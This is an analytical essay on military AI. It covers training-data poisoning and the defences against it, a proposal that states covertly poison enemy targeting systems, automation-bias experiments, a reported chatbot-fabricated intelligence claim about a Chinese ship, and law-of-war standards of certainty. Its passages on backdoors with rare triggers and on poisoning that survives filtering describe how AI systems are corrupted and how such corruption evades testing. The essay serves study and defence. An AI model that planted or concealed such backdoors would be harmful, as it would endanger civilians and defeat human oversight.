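The main official advice is the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the agency wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends recording the provenance of data, meaning where it came from and everything that has happened to it since. Developers can also compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and check it before each use.

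This is effective against tampering. Some public image collections are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address controls what later users download from it. The agencies estimate that gaining enough control to poison one such collection could cost as little as $60. A hash check would catch the substitution, but not a picture that had the wrong label from the beginning. The Minab entry would have passed every integrity check because nobody had tampered with it.

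Independent sources can reveal false information that arrives unaltered, as the webcams did at Odesa. The agencies suggest trusting data from the open web only if it appears on many different sites. This hinders an attacker with one website, but the Pravda network can place the same article on dozens. As with the repeated reports from Curveball, separate origins matter more than the number of copies.

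The agencies also recommend combining several different models. If three models each make errors in 10% of cases, independently of one another, a majority will be wrong in only 2.8% of cases. But if all three learned from the same poisoned data, they may fail together. A majority vote cannot correct this kind of shared error, in which one fault makes many decisions wrong at once.

Filtering is meant to remove bad data before training. The agencies call it a "best-effort endeavor". TildeOpen's developers excluded the Pravda sites by name, which covers only known sources. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, checked 2,183 search results in nine languages and found that a blocklist of propaganda sites missed most of the documents that supported Russian propaganda narratives, because mainstream sites carried those narratives too. The best language model they tried did better by reading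 the content, scoring 0.73 on a measure that combines the share of propaganda found with the share of flags that are right, where 1 is perfect. Blocking sites can also fail when a chatbot is in use. The Decoder reports that after Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly, it cited the network's posts on a Russian social media platform instead.

An imperfect filter can still be worth having. If it removed 90% of an attacker's 250 documents, 25 would remain, well below the 100 that failed to poison models in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The attacker would have to plant about 2,500 to get 250 past the filter. Wrongly discarding a harmless web page does almost no harm. A filter is less likely to stop a more skilful attacker. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that some poisoning can survive defences that inspect and clean the training data.

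Some of the official advice needs updating. The agencies suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples when there are few of them. This works in the vehicle example, where the split depends on an average, but it does not work well against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied five months later, which succeeded however much clean data was in the training set.

The agencies also say that abrupt changes in a system's performance suggest an attack, while gradual ones more likely come from ordinary changes in the world. This is a reasonable first guess, but a patient attacker can cause gradual changes too.

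Adversarial testing, in which a team tries to make the system fail, is the best way to find out which known tricks it is vulnerable to. If tyres confuse a model, engineers can photograph aircraft with tyres on them and retrain it on the pictures. Backdoors are much harder to find this way because the testers do not know the trigger. If the trigger occurs in one input in a million, a random test of 10,000 inputs has only about a 1% chance of including it.

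Armed forces can apply these defences more easily to some systems than to others. They can control how images from their own sensors are collected and labelled, and they should do so for a targeting classifier. They have far less control over commercial language models, whose training data comes partly from public web pages. The Pentagon offers its staff such models through a platform called GenAI.mil. The agencies advise buyers to ask for a certificate that a model is free of known compromised data. The certificate is worth requesting, but it cannot cover poisoning that nobody has discovered.

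### Should a state poison an enemy's data?

The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should covertly corrupt the data that countries such as China and Russia use to train military AI. An enemy drone might then fail to recognise American vehicles. The operations would require the president's approval and notice to Congress. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

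Conti argues for poisoning largely because it is fairly cheap, while finding it and repairing the damage is expensive. It can begin in peacetime, before the enemy system reaches the battlefield. Even the suspicion of poisoning could help, because an enemy that no longer trusts its software may return to slower human decisions. Conti wants planners to follow the principles of the law of war even where those principles do not strictly apply. He wants them to corrupt only military systems and design any trigger to work only in clearly defined military situations.

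He acknowledges that an enemy might keep using a damaged system, cause civilian deaths with it and blame the United States. Adversaries could also retaliate in kind, and he considers American systems especially vulnerable because they rely on open, commercial and foreign data.

The main objection is that the poisoner cannot be sure what errors will result. Homeland Security Newswire warns that a state that intends only to fool a targeting system may end up causing civilian harm and escalation. In the vehicle example, the poisoned data made military vehicles pass as civilian, which on its own also spared some civilians. But suppose the enemy notices that it is missing targets, does not know why, and lowers the split from 6.4 m to 5.6 m. It would then flag about 540 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, compared with 225 before the poisoning. The enemy would be responsible for firing on them, but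 the poisoner could have foreseen the reaction.

Conti's proposed safeguards also fit badly with some of his methods. A backdoor that works only in the presence of a particular American vehicle has a narrow effect. But he also recommends distortions that build up gradually, because they are harder to detect, and these have no trigger to limit when they take effect. He counts "misfires" among the strategic benefits, although a misfire in a town is what the principle of proportionality is supposed to prevent. A covert attacker will also rarely have a copy of the finished enemy system to test, so any estimate of civilian harm would be little better than a guess.

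A narrow backdoor that hides a state's own forces is comparable to camouflage, and there is a reasonable case for it if the attacker can test it on a close copy of the enemy's system. Degrading an enemy's ability to tell military from civilian targets is much harder to justify, because the people most exposed to the extra errors are civilians living near the fighting, including those the poisoning state may be trying to protect.

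## Does a human check catch the machine's errors?

Testing and filtering leave some errors in any AI system, so armed forces usually have a person approve or reject its recommendations. The protection this gives depends on how often the person catches the system's errors instead of repeating them.

### Why a second check may add little

The surveillance system in the vehicle example flags 585 vehicles, of which 495 are civilian. A reviewer who catches 80% of these false positives leaves 99 civilian vehicles flagged, while one who catches 20% leaves 396.

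Both reviewers could be the same person. The chance that a civilian vehicle gets past both checks is

P(system flags it) × P(reviewer approves it, given that the system flagged it).

Suppose a test on ordinary traffic shows that a reviewer mistakes 20% of civilian vehicles for military ones. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the system's, the reviewer will also approve 20% of the system's false flags. The combined false-positive rate is then 5% × 20% = 1%, or 99 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles. But the civilian vehicles the system flags are those that look military from above, such as lorries with canvas covers, and they may confuse a person too. If three quarters of the 495 false flags would fool anyone who saw the same images, and the reviewer catches 80% of the rest, 396 false flags remain.

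A reviewer who sees only the machine's data tends to miss the same errors. For example, anyone who checked the Minab school against the database that had supplied the target would have found no discrepancy.

Even the better result is not good enough for a strike. If the reviewer approves all 90 flagged military vehicles and 99 civilian ones, fewer than half of the approved targets are military. For nine in ten to be military, the reviewer would have to catch about 98% of the false flags. The review also can't find the 10 military vehicles that the system missed, because the reviewer never sees them. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 10% of the flagged military vehicles raises the number missed from 10 to 19.

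### How people respond to a machine's advice

People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias. They can also tend to reject a machine's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when the machine outperforms people. This is called algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, using a survey experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a recommendation from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

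People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make some soldiers worse at checking it, although the survey compared different people rather than following the same people through training. Those who knew most were also not necessarily experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

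*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the survey group did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right; when it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the survey group.

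Cadets may have resisted bad advice partly because they were better at the task. In practice rounds, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. Cadets were also less inclined to believe that AI is more accurate than people.

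They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so an unjustified claim of thorough testing would presumably have been just as persuasive.

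The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. The researchers counted anyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the advice. They say they included only trials in which the AI contradicted that answer. But the 516 cadet trials are close to the expected number of all easy rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). If the count included all of those rounds, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had already answered correctly.

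*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference. In the first of two experiments, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion. Participants could then change their answer, and had to decide whether to fire a missile. The robot's script included a warning that it could be wrong, but participants did not know that its opinions were random.

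When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases. Their accuracy was 72.1% before they heard from the robot and 53.8% after it disagreed. When the robot agreed, they almost always kept their answer and became more confident, even though the agreement was no evidence that they were right. In the second experiment, which used virtual robots, participants again reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed.

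Changing an answer could be reasonable for a participant who trusted the robot. If a participant who is right 72% of the time believes that the robot is independently right 80% of the time, that belief gives the robot about a 61% chance of being right when they disagree. The mistake was believing that the robot was reliable, and participants received no feedback that could have corrected this belief. Armed forces can give reviewers such feedback if they have measured how often the system is wrong under current conditions.

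The percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable, but the difference between the tasks probably matters. The cadets could look at the aircraft again and compare it with a guide, while the participants in the drone simulation had only their memory of an image shown for less than a second. People seem better able to resist bad advice when they have something to check it against. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend their task to reproduce real military procedures, so the 58.3% is not an estimate of how often drone crews would defer to the machine.

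People's own accounts of how independently they decided are weaker evidence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, none of the participants advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly, and several distrusted a computer's morals. Moral advice may be easier to resist than advice about what is in a picture, but someone swayed by a machine may also believe that the decision was their own.

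Working with a machine can also affect the judgements people later make without it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports non-military experiments in which people who had classified samples with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the help stopped. An analyst who learned the job on a targeting system may therefore give a less independent second opinion than one who did not, even with the system switched off.

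### The Patriot errors of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Three airmen died. The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. People were present, but they had very little time and depended mainly on the system that had made the error. They also had good reason to fear waiting, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their own radar.

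False positives were likely because Iraq fired few missiles while coalition aircraft flew many thousands of sorties. Suppose a group of batteries tracks 10 real missiles and 10,000 friendly flights, and the software mistakes 0.1% of the flights for missiles. Even if it detects every real missile, half of its 20 alarms will be false. A crew that had trained mainly against simulated missile attacks would have expected a much higher proportion of alarms to be real.

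### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The system had apparently misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of missile engines.

He later said he was far from certain. He thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not the five that the satellite system reported, and he knew the system was new and not fully reliable. Ground radar did not confirm the launches. His expectation about a first strike and the radar evidence both came from outside the satellite data, so his check was much more independent than those of the Patriot crews.

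The low base rate of surprise attacks also supported him. Suppose that on any given night the chance of a surprise attack was 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm from the new system was 1 in 1,000. Even if the system detected every real attack, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. That is a strong reason to look for confirmation, but it does not by itself justify ignoring an alarm, since missing a real attack could be catastrophic.

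Petrov is famous because he was right, and a single success cannot show how often other officers would have made the same choice. He also had no authority to launch missiles, so if he had reported the warning as genuine, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to believe it.

### The Chinese ship report

The US military's near-boarding of a Chinese ship became public in September 2026 through a CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The report relied on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has not confirmed it.

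According to the sources, the incident happened in the Middle East in the spring, during the war with Iran. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot, which drew on public and secret information, wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military.

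Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four of CNN's sources said the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Officials discovered the error when they looked more closely at the intelligence shortly before the operation was due to begin. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

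CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. It also did not report where the ship was going, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* later quoted a defence official who declined to discuss specific intelligence reports but said the department was committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

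The analyst was the first human check and failed to catch the error. The standard format then made the error harder to spot, because readers could not tell that the central claim had come from a chatbot. As with Curveball's reports, it made little difference how many people read the claim if none of them checked its source. A check against the underlying intelligence caught the error.

More experienced analysts caught the mistake, according to the Indian Express. Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without checking them enough, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*. This is an impression that may be true, but the West Point cadets, who were in their early twenties, did fairly well.

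We can't tell from one caught error what share of such errors people catch. Officials had an obvious reason to check this claim again, because boarding a Chinese ship is so unusual and dangerous. They might have paid less attention to a false claim about one building on a list of 1,000 targets. One of CNN's sources said that similar AI fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Officials also told CNN that there was no single standard for verifying the tools' output, and that AI was putting analysts under pressure to report faster.

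### Less time for each target

Maven sped up the preparation of target lists for the war with Iran and got information to senior commanders for decision in minutes instead of hours or days, according to *What is Human in Judgment?*, which cites Katrina Manson's March 2026 Bloomberg article.

If software assembles a target file in minutes, staff can spend the hours they save on verifying it. But each target may get less attention than before if commanders use that time to approve more of them.

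Smaller staffs can have the same effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* also reports that a team of twenty at the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 people. Suppose each group works for 12 hours on 1,000 targets, roughly the number that US forces hit on the first day of the war with Iran. The larger group has 24 hours of staff time for each target, and the smaller one has about 14 minutes. Software now does much of the larger group's work, so the time for checking has fallen by much less than these figures suggest. Still, 14 minutes is not long to compare old and new satellite images, find out who uses a building and settle any doubts.

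In the vehicle example, reviewing 585 flags takes about 98 hours at ten minutes each, but less than ten hours at one minute each. If hurrying lowers the reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 20%, the reviewer misses another 297 wrongly flagged civilian vehicles. This drop is hypothetical, and there appears to be no public measurement of how military reviewers' catch rates change with the time available. Checking can suffer long before reviews shrink to the few seconds that early reports alleged for Israel's Lavender system.

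### Should a person have the last word?

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, thinks that armed forces trust the final human check too much. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that a last-minute human override is least reliable where the stakes are highest. In lower-stakes work such as traffic management, errors are visible and officials can revisit their decisions. In combat, time is short and a strike is often irreversible. The operator has the same gaps in information as the system, can process less information, and may be under severe stress.

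Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to one. They look at how it moves, when it appears and whether its behaviour is unusual for the area. If these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, Santoro argues, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, the soldier is relying on intuition when it is likely to fail. He answers the objection that combat is too varied for any training data by arguing that a situation too new for a model may also be too new for one person under extreme pressure.

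He concludes that the balance between false positives and false negatives must be set in the system's design, according to military doctrine, rules of engagement and the law. Operators should watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as an unexpected change in the pattern of attacks, and should not second-guess individual decisions. He would hold designers, buyers and commanders responsible according to their part in an error, as military law already distinguishes an honest mistake from negligence.

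Santoro is right about the balance of errors. If each operator decides under fire how much worse a wrongful strike is than a missed threat, whether people in the same situation are killed will depend on who is on duty. The balance still needs review after a system enters service, because a threshold chosen for one base rate may work badly at another.

The Patriot errors support much of the rest of his argument. The crews had little time and little independent information, so they were poorly placed to correct the software. The errors also support his case for monitoring whole systems. Each crew saw only its own screen, but someone comparing incidents across all the batteries could have recognised a wider problem in the ten days between the two shootdowns.

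Overriding a machine can itself cause a disaster. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Petrov's decision and the Chinese ship report are harder for Santoro to explain, because the stakes were enormous and in both cases people caught the error late. He could reply that better design would have made their interventions unnecessary. The Soviet system could have withheld an alarm until radar confirmed it, although that would have shortened the warning by several minutes. A rule could have required analysts to check a chatbot's claim against the original intelligence before circulating it. Both safeguards would have been more dependable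 than relying on someone to become suspicious. But designers can only write rules for failures they have thought of, and the Soviet designers had apparently not allowed enough for sunlight on clouds.

In the white van argument, Santoro also treats the operator's information as fixed. He limits his claim to an operator "with no more information than the system itself possesses", but people can often find out more. They can ask local police who owns the van, wait to see who gets out, or send a drone to look from another angle.

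Gathering new information can help far more than getting a second opinion on the original images. Suppose a ground-level check of the 585 flagged vehicles, made independently of those images, correctly identifies 90% of the military ones and mistakes 5% of the civilian ones for military. About 81 military and 25 civilian vehicles would remain flagged. The military share would rise from 15% to 77%, still too low for a cautious commander to strike but high enough to make a third check worthwhile.

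Engineers can also program a system to request another look when its confidence is low. That would not have helped at Minab, where nothing in the database entry indicated doubt. A person who knew the town might have asked whether the building was still part of the naval compound. Reviewers need time to check such things and the authority to delay a strike while they do. Without that time and authority, Santoro's scepticism about the final check is justified, and commanders should not count a reviewer's approval as a second safeguard.

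## How certain does the law of war require an attacker to be?

The law of war limits how much doubt an attacker may accept, mainly through Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies mostly to wars between states. The treaty requires attackers to check their targets and to hold fire in cases of doubt, but it does not define doubt or set a required level of confidence.

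### The treaty rules on error

The basic rule, called distinction, allows attacks only on military objectives and on people who are fighting. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. An object's status can therefore change. For example, a school becomes a military objective if soldiers turn it into a barracks, and regains its protection once they leave.

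| Rule | Article | What an attacker or state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of civilian status | 50 and 52 | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian, and treat a house, school or other normally civilian object as civilian |
| Verification | 57 | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not |
| Ban on indiscriminate attacks | 51 | Direct each attack at a specific military objective, with weapons that can be aimed at one and whose effects stay within the treaty's limits |
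| Weapons review | 36 | Determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances |

Many states read "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A force with better tools therefore has to do more. American planners could have compared old and new satellite images of the Minab school, which a militia without satellites could not have done. Lack of time is a good excuse for a crew under fire, but a much weaker one for a force that chose the date of its attack.

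The presumption covers the doubt that remains after these checks. It protects people generally, but only those objects that normally serve civilian purposes. It may not cover a pickup truck of a model that both farmers and soldiers use, although the attacker would still have to verify what the truck was.

### States outside the treaty

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Türkiye have not. The treaty therefore did not bind the United States, Israel or Iran in the 2026 war, and its explicit presumption in favour of schools applied at Minab only to the extent that it is also customary law. Customary law is the set of rules that states follow because they believe they are legally obliged to, and it binds them without a treaty. States broadly accept that distinction and feasible precautions are customary, but disagree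 about whether the presumption and weapons review are.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which advises American commanders and military lawyers, used to say that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. Since its July 2023 revision, it has instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

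The revision makes civilian status the default but does not specify how strong the contrary information has to be. For example, a commander could argue that the single old report behind the strike on a supposed headquarters at Tabqa in Syria "indicated" a military objective.

Even states that joined the treaty disagree about how to treat doubt. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

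### From reasonable belief to near certainty

The least demanding of the usual standards is based on what a reasonable attacker would have believed. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The trial judges held that a soldier must not attack a person when it is unreasonable, given the circumstances and information available, to believe that the person is a combatant. Michael Schmitt, a leading scholar of targeting law, similarly describes the relevant doubt as doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold fire.

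American rules of engagement for Iraq in 2003 required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. This sounds stricter than reasonable belief, but nobody has established by how much. The highest standard comes from President Obama's 2013 guidance for strikes away from active battlefields, which required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Obama adopted this standard as policy, and the United States did not claim that the law required it.

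The legal philosopher Adil Haque argues, notably in *Law and Morality at War* (2017), that how confident an attacker must be depends on what is at stake in each decision. Holding fire is far more dangerous when a man approaching a checkpoint may be wearing a bomb than when a man asleep in a house may be a fighter, so it seems reasonable to require less certainty at the checkpoint.

The threshold formula from the vehicle example shows the appeal of this idea and its main difficulty. If leaving the sleeping man alone would be only a ninth as bad as killing an innocent man, the threshold is 90%. But if the bomber could do 19 times as much harm as a wrongful shooting, the formula permits firing when there is only a 5% chance that the man at the checkpoint is a bomber, and so a 95% chance that he is innocent.

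The presumption of civilian status should rule that out. An attacker who sees a 40% chance that someone is a fighter thinks the person is probably a civilian, and so cannot reasonably believe that the person is a fighter. The legal minimum must therefore be above 50%, although the treaty does not specify how far above. Above that minimum, it is more sensible to vary the required certainty with the stakes than to demand the same certainty at a checkpoint and in a planned raid. Commanders may still overstate the danger of waiting, or accept weaker evidence because a target is valuable, which would give people who happen to resemble an enemy general less protection than other civilians.

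### Why lawyers avoid percentages

Lawyers have good reasons to resist setting a numerical threshold for certainty. A soldier at a checkpoint has no calibrated probability and would have to invent one. A fixed threshold would also not account for differences in time, danger and available information. Some commanders might treat a published threshold of 90% certainty as permission to be wrong one time in ten, and not try to reduce the error further.

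In 2011, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina of war crimes, partly over the shelling of towns in 1995. They treated shells that had landed more than 200 metres from any military objective as evidence of an unlawful attack. The appeals judges unanimously found that the evidence did not support the 200-metre standard, and a majority overturned the convictions the following year. A margin based on tests of the same guns at the same ranges would have been much easier to defend.

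Avoiding numbers also has a drawback, because people can agree on a phrase while meaning very different things by it. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to write it, meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. People who use the phrase "reasonable certainty" may disagree in a similar way, and a review after a strike can hardly detect this if nobody recorded a probability.

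Leaving the required certainty vague is harder with software, because someone has to set the software's decision threshold even if the law does not. A commander can keep reasonableness as the legal test and still require a written threshold for each system, with the evidence for it, so that reviewers can dispute the number.

### Honest and reasonable mistakes

In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic then examined mistakes of fact in a series of articles for the blog EJIL:Talk!. He distinguishes a mistake that is only honest, meaning the attacker really held the false belief, from one that is also reasonable, meaning a careful person with the same information and time could have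 made it too.

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it negates the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. A soldier who sincerely but carelessly takes civilians for fighters is therefore generally not guilty of intentionally attacking civilians. The state may still have broken its duty to verify targets, because it can break that duty without intending to harm civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest but unreasonable mistake also breaks the rule of distinction itself.

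Iran says the crew that shot down Flight 752 had moved its launcher without properly realigning it, so the airliner appeared to be coming from the wrong direction. On that account, the mistake may have been honest but was hardly reasonable, because alignment is a basic step and civilian aircraft were still using the airport.

A mistake can also be reasonable for the person who makes it but unreasonable for the organisation. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had wrongly identified the building as a Yugoslav arms agency. Databases that should have revealed the error did not have the embassy's current location. A committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor concluded that neither the aircrew nor senior leaders who had received wrong information from another agency should be held criminally responsible. The United States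 later paid China $28 million for the damage.

The same reasoning may protect the crew that launched the missiles at Minab. It gives the United States as a state much less protection, because one of its analysts had noticed the changes to the site years earlier. The UN fact-finding mission described the failure as going "beyond negligence", which matters because ordinary carelessness can breach the duty to verify but is not generally enough for a war crime.

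### Relying on a system's error rate

If a commander knows a system's error rate, whether it is reasonable to rely on its flags depends on how often they are right where the commander will use it. On the road with 100 military vehicles among 10,000, only 15% of flags were right, so no attacker could reasonably rely on a flag alone. On the front-line road, the same system's flags were right about 95% of the time, which might support a strike if no better check were feasible. But a commander who approves 200 such strikes should expect about ten to be wrong, and the duty to verify still requires any feasible check that would find some of them.

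If nobody has measured a system's error rate, its output justifies a closer look but rarely an attack. Without test results, a user could not have known, for example, that the US Air Force's experimental program was "confidently wrong". An incoming missile may leave no time for other checks. But the state could have tested the system before fielding it, so it should not be able to excuse a wrongful strike by saying it did not know the error rate.

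Results from elsewhere help only if staff have good reason to think that the terrain, sensors, targets and enemy are similar. Staff can test this with a small local check. If they examine 60 randomly chosen flags and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of flags from that area are wrong. They would need to repeat the check if the season changed or the enemy introduced new decoys.

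The person deciding on an attack also has to be told about a system's known faults. Suppose a developer knows that a classifier fails in snow but nobody tells the commander. The commander's mistake may be reasonable, but the state that bought the classifier and failed to pass on the warning has a much weaker defence. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether existing law leaves a gap in accountability when responsibility is spread this way.

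### When is a weapon indiscriminate by nature?

No treaty sets an error rate at which a weapon becomes indiscriminate. The Yugoslavia tribunal faced a related problem in the case of Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader whose forces fired Orkan rockets at Zagreb in May 1995. At a range of about 50 km, the rockets could miss by roughly a kilometre, and each scattered bomblets. The trial judges considered the weapon's characteristics and how the attackers had used it, and concluded that it could not hit specific targets from that distance.

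The same approach applies to misidentification. The vehicle classifier flags 90% of military vehicles and 5% of civilian ones, which makes it 18 times as likely to flag a military vehicle. A weapon that attacked every vehicle it flagged could therefore tell the two groups apart. Yet on the road with 9,900 civilian vehicles, 85% of its attacks would hit civilians. In a desert battle with 100 military vehicles and ten civilian ones, more than 99% of its attacks would hit military vehicles. Using it on the road would be indiscriminate on any sensible reading of Article 51, while using it in the desert might be lawful.

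A weapon would most clearly be indiscriminate by nature if it attacked military and civilian vehicles at about the same rate in every setting. It would also qualify if it behaved so erratically that nobody could find conditions in which to control it. Most working classifiers would not fit either description, so a ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons offers little protection against the use of a weapon in a setting where it is unsuitable, if it is tolerable elsewhere.

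Weapons review can address this because it covers use in "some or all circumstances". A reviewer could approve a system for warships on the open sea but not for vehicles in towns. Many states have no review procedure. Ukraine's delegate at the UN talks said that some states outside Additional Protocol I have effective reviews, while some parties to it have none, according to an unofficial machine transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

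The *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and banning their use against people. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. A system could recognise the bus perfectly and still attack it unlawfully after the soldiers have left. The restriction would prevent many such errors, but it would also forbid some attacks that are lawful today.

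### Ruses, perfidy and foreseeable deception

Article 37 allows ruses such as camouflage, decoys (dummy tanks, for example), mock operations and misinformation. It forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting trust in a legal protection, intending to betray that trust. A fighter who pretends to surrender and then shoots commits perfidy. Separate rules forbid misuse of the red cross emblem even when nobody is hurt.

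States have not settled whether deceiving an enemy's AI can be perfidy. Suppose a force paints a tank with a pattern that people see as ordinary camouflage but that makes an enemy classifier label it an ambulance. The crew then drives up to an enemy position and opens fire. The better view is that this is perfidy, because the enemy commander relied on the classifier to protect ambulances and the crew exploited that restraint to kill. One could argue that it is only a ruse, since software has no trust to betray. A pattern that only made the tank look like bare ground would be lawful.

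Deception can shift part of the blame to the deceiver. A force that places decoys beside homes exposes civilians to attack and breaches its duty to take feasible precautions to protect them. But under Article 51, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. The attacker still has to verify the target and weigh the expected harm to nearby civilians.

An attacker fooled by a new and convincing trick can make a good case that the mistake was reasonable. That case weakens once the trick is known. If three of the last ten tips from a district turned out to be false, an officer cannot reasonably treat the next unconfirmed tip as 90% reliable. The officer must find evidence from outside the informant's control, or hold fire if the doubt remains. The same applies to a database that staff know is out of date, even if no enemy has tampered with it.

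### What the UN talks decided in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) tried to draft the elements of a possible agreement. Its December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), would have banned the use of autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It also called for realistic testing, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and measures against automation bias.

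A July 2026 draft added that the functions that identify and engage targets should be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC argued that this requirement and the ban on unforeseeable effects would put into practice the existing prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

The experts could not agree on how much reliability to require. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair removed "adequate" to reduce ambiguity. On 2 September Australia, France and Singapore asked to put "adequately" or "sufficiently" back in. Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others were still asking what standard the text required. Britain pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. Ukraine considered reliability a matter of common sense, since any responsible commander would want it. "Adequately" would have left the required level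 of reliability open, much as "reasonable" does elsewhere in the law, but without a qualifier the text could seem to require perfect reliability.

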